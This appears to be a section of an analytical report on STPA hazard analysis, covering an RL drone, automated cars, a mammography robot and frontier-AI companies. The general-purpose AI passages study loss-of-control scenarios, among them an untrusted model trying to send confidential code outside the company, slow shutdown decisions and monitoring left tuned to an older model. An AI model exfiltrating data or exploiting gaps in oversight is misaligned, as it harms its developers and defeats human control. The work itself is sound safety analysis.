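Supporters of STPA-Sec can reply that a constraint on the effect also blocks attacks nobody has thought of. The limit on ballast water, for example, would work against an unknown virus as well as a known one. This reply holds if the attacker cannot change the limit. *HVA_CPS proposal*, which also starts from hazards and then looks for ways an attacker could cause them, warns that an attack may cause harm if both the control system and the protection system are vulnerable. The reply also assumes that the model includes the relevant connections. On the ReVolt,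 researchers added a 4G link to the model only when they followed the data instead of the control loops. Because systems and threats change, *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* advises against treating threat modelling as a one-time task.

STPA-Sec also doesn't find coding flaws. An analyst can write that an attacker takes over the engine controller without knowing which programming error makes this possible. Sahay and colleagues say a detailed analysis of the component must follow. The people who do that work, such as code reviewers and penetration testers, can use the STPA-Sec results to see where a flaw would be most dangerous. In the nuclear feedwater example, a security team could begin with the ten digital components that appeared in cut sets.

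The method takes little account of an attacker's means, so it does not distinguish a scenario that any amateur could carry out from one that would take a government years. Young and Leveson accept this because they consider the design easier to control than the adversary. But a company with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to deal with first. Sahay and colleagues write that STRIDE has the same gap, and that it relies on the person leading the assessment to consider the attacker's skill and how easy each component is to attack. Their own likelihood scale for STRIDE, however, includes the attacker's motivation and ability and whether known exploits exist. An STPA-Sec team could rate its scenarios on the same scale after step four, once it has recorded the ones that seem too difficult for anyone to attempt.

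## Does the method work when a controller is a trained model?

Once engineers had found the Mars Polar Lander's flaw, they fixed it with one line of code. A trained model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training program adjusted on examples. Engineers usually can't tell from the parameters what rule the model follows.

Suppose the brake designers replaced the BSCU's touchdown logic with a neural network trained on recorded landings. Investigators at Warsaw could point to a 72-knot threshold in the design, but the network would have no stated threshold. It might not have a variable that means "landed", in which case analysts could not compare its process model with the true state. Retraining it on more wet-runway landings might make it worse in crosswinds. Its mistakes could also depend on something nobody had thought to list, such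 as a vibration common at the airports in the training data.

Much of the STPA would stay the same. Too little deceleration on landing is still a hazard, and UCA-1 still describes a BSCU that doesn't brake during the landing roll. Because the context in a UCA is the true state, analysts can write it without knowing how the controller works inside. The new work is mostly in steps two and four:

| Step | What stays the same | What analysts have to add |
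|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | The whole step, for a system with a fixed job | Limits on the job, if the model can do almost anything |
| 2. Control structure | Commands, feedback and authority around the model | The people who choose training data and approve updates |
| 3. Unsafe control actions | The four types and the true context | Names for behaviour, if the model gives no separate commands |
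| 4. Loss scenarios | Causes in sensors, command paths and the controlled process | Tests of the model, repeated after each retraining |

### A drone among trees

The most detailed attempt to supply the new material is by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

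r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the designers want, including safety, has to go into that one sum.

Their procedure keeps STPA's first step and changes the rest:

1. Train the policy on the whole mission.
2. Divide the mission into phases, using expert judgement, and test the policy on each phase separately.
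3. Write UCAs for each phase.
4. Disturb the tests with wind, sensor noise or slow actuators, and look for the conditions in which the policy fails.
5. Set operating limits, or change the reward and the training conditions, and test again.

They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. The drone was modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. One hazard was coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, they divided the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The four UCAs are failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there is none, avoiding an obstacle too late, and avoiding an obstacle too weakly.

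The network gives no "avoid the obstacle" command; that is the analysts' name for a stretch of its behaviour. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term than "unsafe control actions". They also put weak avoidance under "stopped too soon, applied too long", though under the handbook's definitions it would be "provided". This matters because they later saw avoidance that was too strong as well as too weak, and their table has no entry for too strong a manoeuvre near an obstacle.

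The drone's success rate at passing a single tree fell sharply in stronger wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, it was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced the failures mainly to avoidance that was too strong or too weak. They showed that failures correlated with wind, but could not explain why the network responded to wind as it did.

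The results don't support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, among obstacles like those in training. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is the first hazard on their list, but they counted those flights as successes because it got past. Twenty flights without a failure are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

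The near passes are nevertheless the best argument for the method. The 100% success rate did not reveal them, but the list of hazards gave the testers a reason to measure distance. The wind result is less impressive, since anyone who varied the wind would have found it, and the study did not compare the method with ordinary testing.

The team used the findings to change the training, adding a stage of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They left the results of retraining for later work, so nobody yet knows whether this part of the method helps.

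A penalty is also weaker than a constraint. In the tests, they scored a pass at distance d metres as

−5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

which gives −2 at 0.15 metres. If the training reward used the same formula, a policy that gained more than 2 from a shorter path would still do better by flying close.

Searching for dangerous conditions can also take a very large number of flights. The procedure lists seven measurable disturbances: sensor noise, blocked view, sensor delay, actuator lag, actuator noise, wind and fog. Five levels of each give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, or about 1.6 million flights at 20 per combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the important regions more heavily, but this requires some idea of which regions matter. They acknowledge that the search may miss rare cases and that a simulation may not include every danger of a real forest.

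### Cars that misread the road

In an automated car, the trained part may be only the perception system, which works out from cameras and other sensors what is on the road. Suppose it classifies a stationary trailer as an overhead sign, and the car never commands the brakes. The camera and brakes work, and the network computes what its parameters specify. An FMEA limited to broken parts would miss this error. In Thomas's procedure for step four, it clearly belongs to class 2, unsafe feedback.

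Placing perception in the control structure takes some thought. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, studied a highway pilot that drives by itself while a person stays ready to take over. Perception feeds a model of nearby objects to three levels of controller. The strategic controller chooses the goal of the trip, the tactical controller decides on manoeuvres, and the operational controller steers and changes speed to follow the chosen path. Because the operational controller only follows that path, it could do so perfectly and still drive into a trailer.

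Yang and colleagues wanted to find situations that are both dangerous and unknown, a category in the car standard ISO 21448. Any list of situations made in advance is enormous and never complete. They argue that analysts should instead derive the situations from how the car, its controllers and its surroundings interact, which makes completeness at least possible in theory. But the control structure only prompts an analyst to ask what happens if perception misses an object. It can't show that a particular network misses trailers in low sun. Someone has to discover that by testing or on the road.

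Their early results don't settle how well the structure works. They report 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but these counts leave out the tactical controller, which they consider the most critical. The ten unsafe control actions they publish are broad. For example, one covers missing or incorrect steering or speed control during cruise control.

In some newer designs, one network drives directly from sensor data, with no separate perception system. *UniSTPA* (2025) points out that ordinary STPA then shows the whole driving system as a single box. It proposes defining hazards for each stage of the system's life and drawing a layered control structure that covers development as well as driving. Analysts then look for UCAs at every stage and in every module. This suits trained models, since a poor choice of training data can be as dangerous as bad code, but it makes an already long analysis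 much longer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists other work on the same problem, including an STPA-based way to write safety requirements for learned perception.

### A robot that holds the patient

People can supply some of the judgement that a trained model lacks, but they also add unsafe control actions. In a mammogram, the patient has to hold a tiring position, and staff can't support her because of the radiation. Stefanakos, Bradley and a team at York are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot, to hold patients who lack upper-body strength. It estimates the patient's posture from body heat and adjusts its grip using force sensors.

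*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) first models the procedure as eight stages, drawn up with help from radiographers and a spinal injuries charity. It then uses SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to look for technical deviations, and applies STPA only to the actions of the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might accept a posture before the patient has settled, or trigger the X-ray without checking that the patient is still. A patient might move during positioning or not report pain.

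They also list seven common user errors, such as acting too early and trusting the automation too much. Some of these, such as unclear feedback from the system, are causes that the handbook would leave to step four. Training can't remove most of the patient's errors, because she encounters the robot only once every three years.

The robot had 19 requirements before the analysis. The team tightened all of them and added eight:

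| Source of the change | Requirements tightened | Requirements added |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

One new requirement locks the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Another has the robot show when a posture estimate is provisional. Both are good safeguards against haste but do less about an estimate that is steady and wrong. In that case, the robot could report a stable posture, and the radiographer would be the only remaining check. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a planned procedure and expert opinion, so they do not yet know whether real users make these errors or whether the new requirements prevent them.

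### General-purpose AI

The drone, the car and the robot each have one job, but general-purpose models, such as the language models that write computer code, can be used for many. Analysts therefore have to choose a particular use and define the system around that use.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) treats a whole AI company as the system. A model that the company doesn't fully trust writes code and runs experiments for its researchers, and it has access to confidential files. One unsafe control action is that the development team waits too long to shut the model down after it tries to send confidential code outside the company. The causes in the loss scenario are organisational: the company wants to finish an important project, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

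None of these causes is a property of the model, so a test of the model alone would not find them. Mylius compared his results with an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same setting and found that STPA had made several more causes explicit. But the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same hours on the problem without a method. He claims only that unstructured analysis may miss such causes, and accepts that another systematic method might also find them.

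Two of the four UCAs he follows up also don't count as UCAs under the handbook's rules. In one, a program sends the right command to reset the model's memory, but the reset doesn't work. This belongs in step four because the command was safe but was carried out badly.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats people as the controllers and the trained model as part of the process they control. It gives analysts a table of prompts that connect faults in a control loop to features of AI. For example, an operator's mental model may be out of date because an update changed the trained model's behaviour, or because conditions no longer resemble the training data.

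Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses a model to screen messages for bomb threats. In one scenario, an operator adds a keyword to the model's instructions and its accuracy falls elsewhere. In another, suspects change their coded language while the update that would catch it waits for testing and approval. The analysis lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The team should have added a loss for false alarms, which occur in some of the scenarios and can harm innocent people.

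In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied STPA to a generic AI company whose model writes code for internal use. The controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the model. The model is also a controlled process, because the other two can give it commands.

| | Confidential research | Message screening | Internal coding |
|---|---|---|---|
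| Date | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Controllers | Teams, ordinary programs and models | Human operators | Safety team, engineer and model |
| Main controlled process | The model's work and the company's files | Screening system that contains a model | The company's code |
| Hazards | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| UCAs | 15 published, for four commands | 4 | 22, for seven commands |
| Loss scenarios | 4 published | 13 | About 250, condensed to 35 |

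The 250 scenarios, the largest number in the table, warrant some caution. A language model drafted them, and the researchers found them far too detailed to use. A second model sorted them into 35 groups, which are more helpful. In one group, the safety team sees that it must stop the model, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In another, each controller assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem.

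Some of the paper's links to hazards are doubtful. It connects stopping a model that is working normally to the hazard that safeguards don't match the model's capabilities, but it is hard to see how one leads to the other. The harm would probably be lost or half-finished work, which is not among the eight hazards.

The same researchers used two related methods to find problems that their STPA missed. With one, which examines early plans for gaps, they found that companies' public documents name someone who can widen the use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. With the other, which studies how everyday work varies, they found that a company could switch to a new model while its monitoring was still adjusted to the old one. Every update to a trained controller is therefore a reason to reopen the analysis.

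### Hazards without clear limits

A general-purpose model has no short list of quantities to control, unlike the aircraft, where the list was deceleration, acceleration and steering. Mylius needed 18 hazards for a single threat, the leak of confidential code, whereas the handbook's rule of thumb is seven to ten for a whole system.

One response is to limit what the model is used for. Engineers approve an automated highway-driving system only for certain roads, speeds and weather. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* similarly lists as a hazard any task outside the range for which the company has validated the model. This is sensible, but somebody must define that range and notice when a task falls outside it. A car can check whether it is on a highway much more easily than a company can check whether a programming request is of a kind it has tested.

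### Constraints that nobody can test or enforce

Inverting a hazard does not always produce a usable requirement. Engineers could calculate the missing number of seconds in C-3 and check it with a stopwatch. But one of the constraints for the AI company requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. Safeguards and capabilities have no common unit, and the company may not know all the capabilities. Another constraint requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the AI system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed.

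The follow-up to that second constraint is much better. It requires the company to slow the model down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. Engineers can test this by submitting a harmless change and checking that it doesn't take effect before someone reviews it.

Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Programmers can write C-2 into a conventional BSCU and, with a suitable model, prove that the software obeys it. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such proofs become very hard as a trained network grows, and usually require a simplified version of the network. Engineers could instead add a simple controller that can overrule the network. On the aircraft, this might be a circuit that blocks the Brake command during a normal takeoff. The circuit would have to distinguish a normal takeoff from a rejected one, but engineers could at least read its rule.

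*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* makes adding controllers a regular part of the method. When a constraint has no adequate controller, the analysts design one and add it to the diagram. They then repeat the analysis, because the new controller has unsafe control actions too. For example, a program that checks a model's answers might suppress correct ones.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the method could work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that modelling an uncontrollable system would still be useful if it persuaded the designers not to build it. However, a control structure can't show by itself whether a system is controllable, because drawing a command as an arrow doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it. Analysts would need other evidence that the command works.

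### Few checks against events

The drone flew in a simulation, the mammography procedure is a plan, and the three studies of general-purpose AI used imagined or generic organisations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that its researchers had no operational data to confirm that the hazards occur, so they did not rank them. They also expected that other analysts would draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

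The closest thing to a test of the method comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. Mylius doesn't say whether the engineers already knew about those incidents when they began the analysis.

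He recommends a similar pilot at an AI company. One or two people would analyse one threat, compare their findings with the company's existing list of risks, and record the hours they spent. If the company also kept both lists and checked them against later incidents, it could find out which list had predicted them better.
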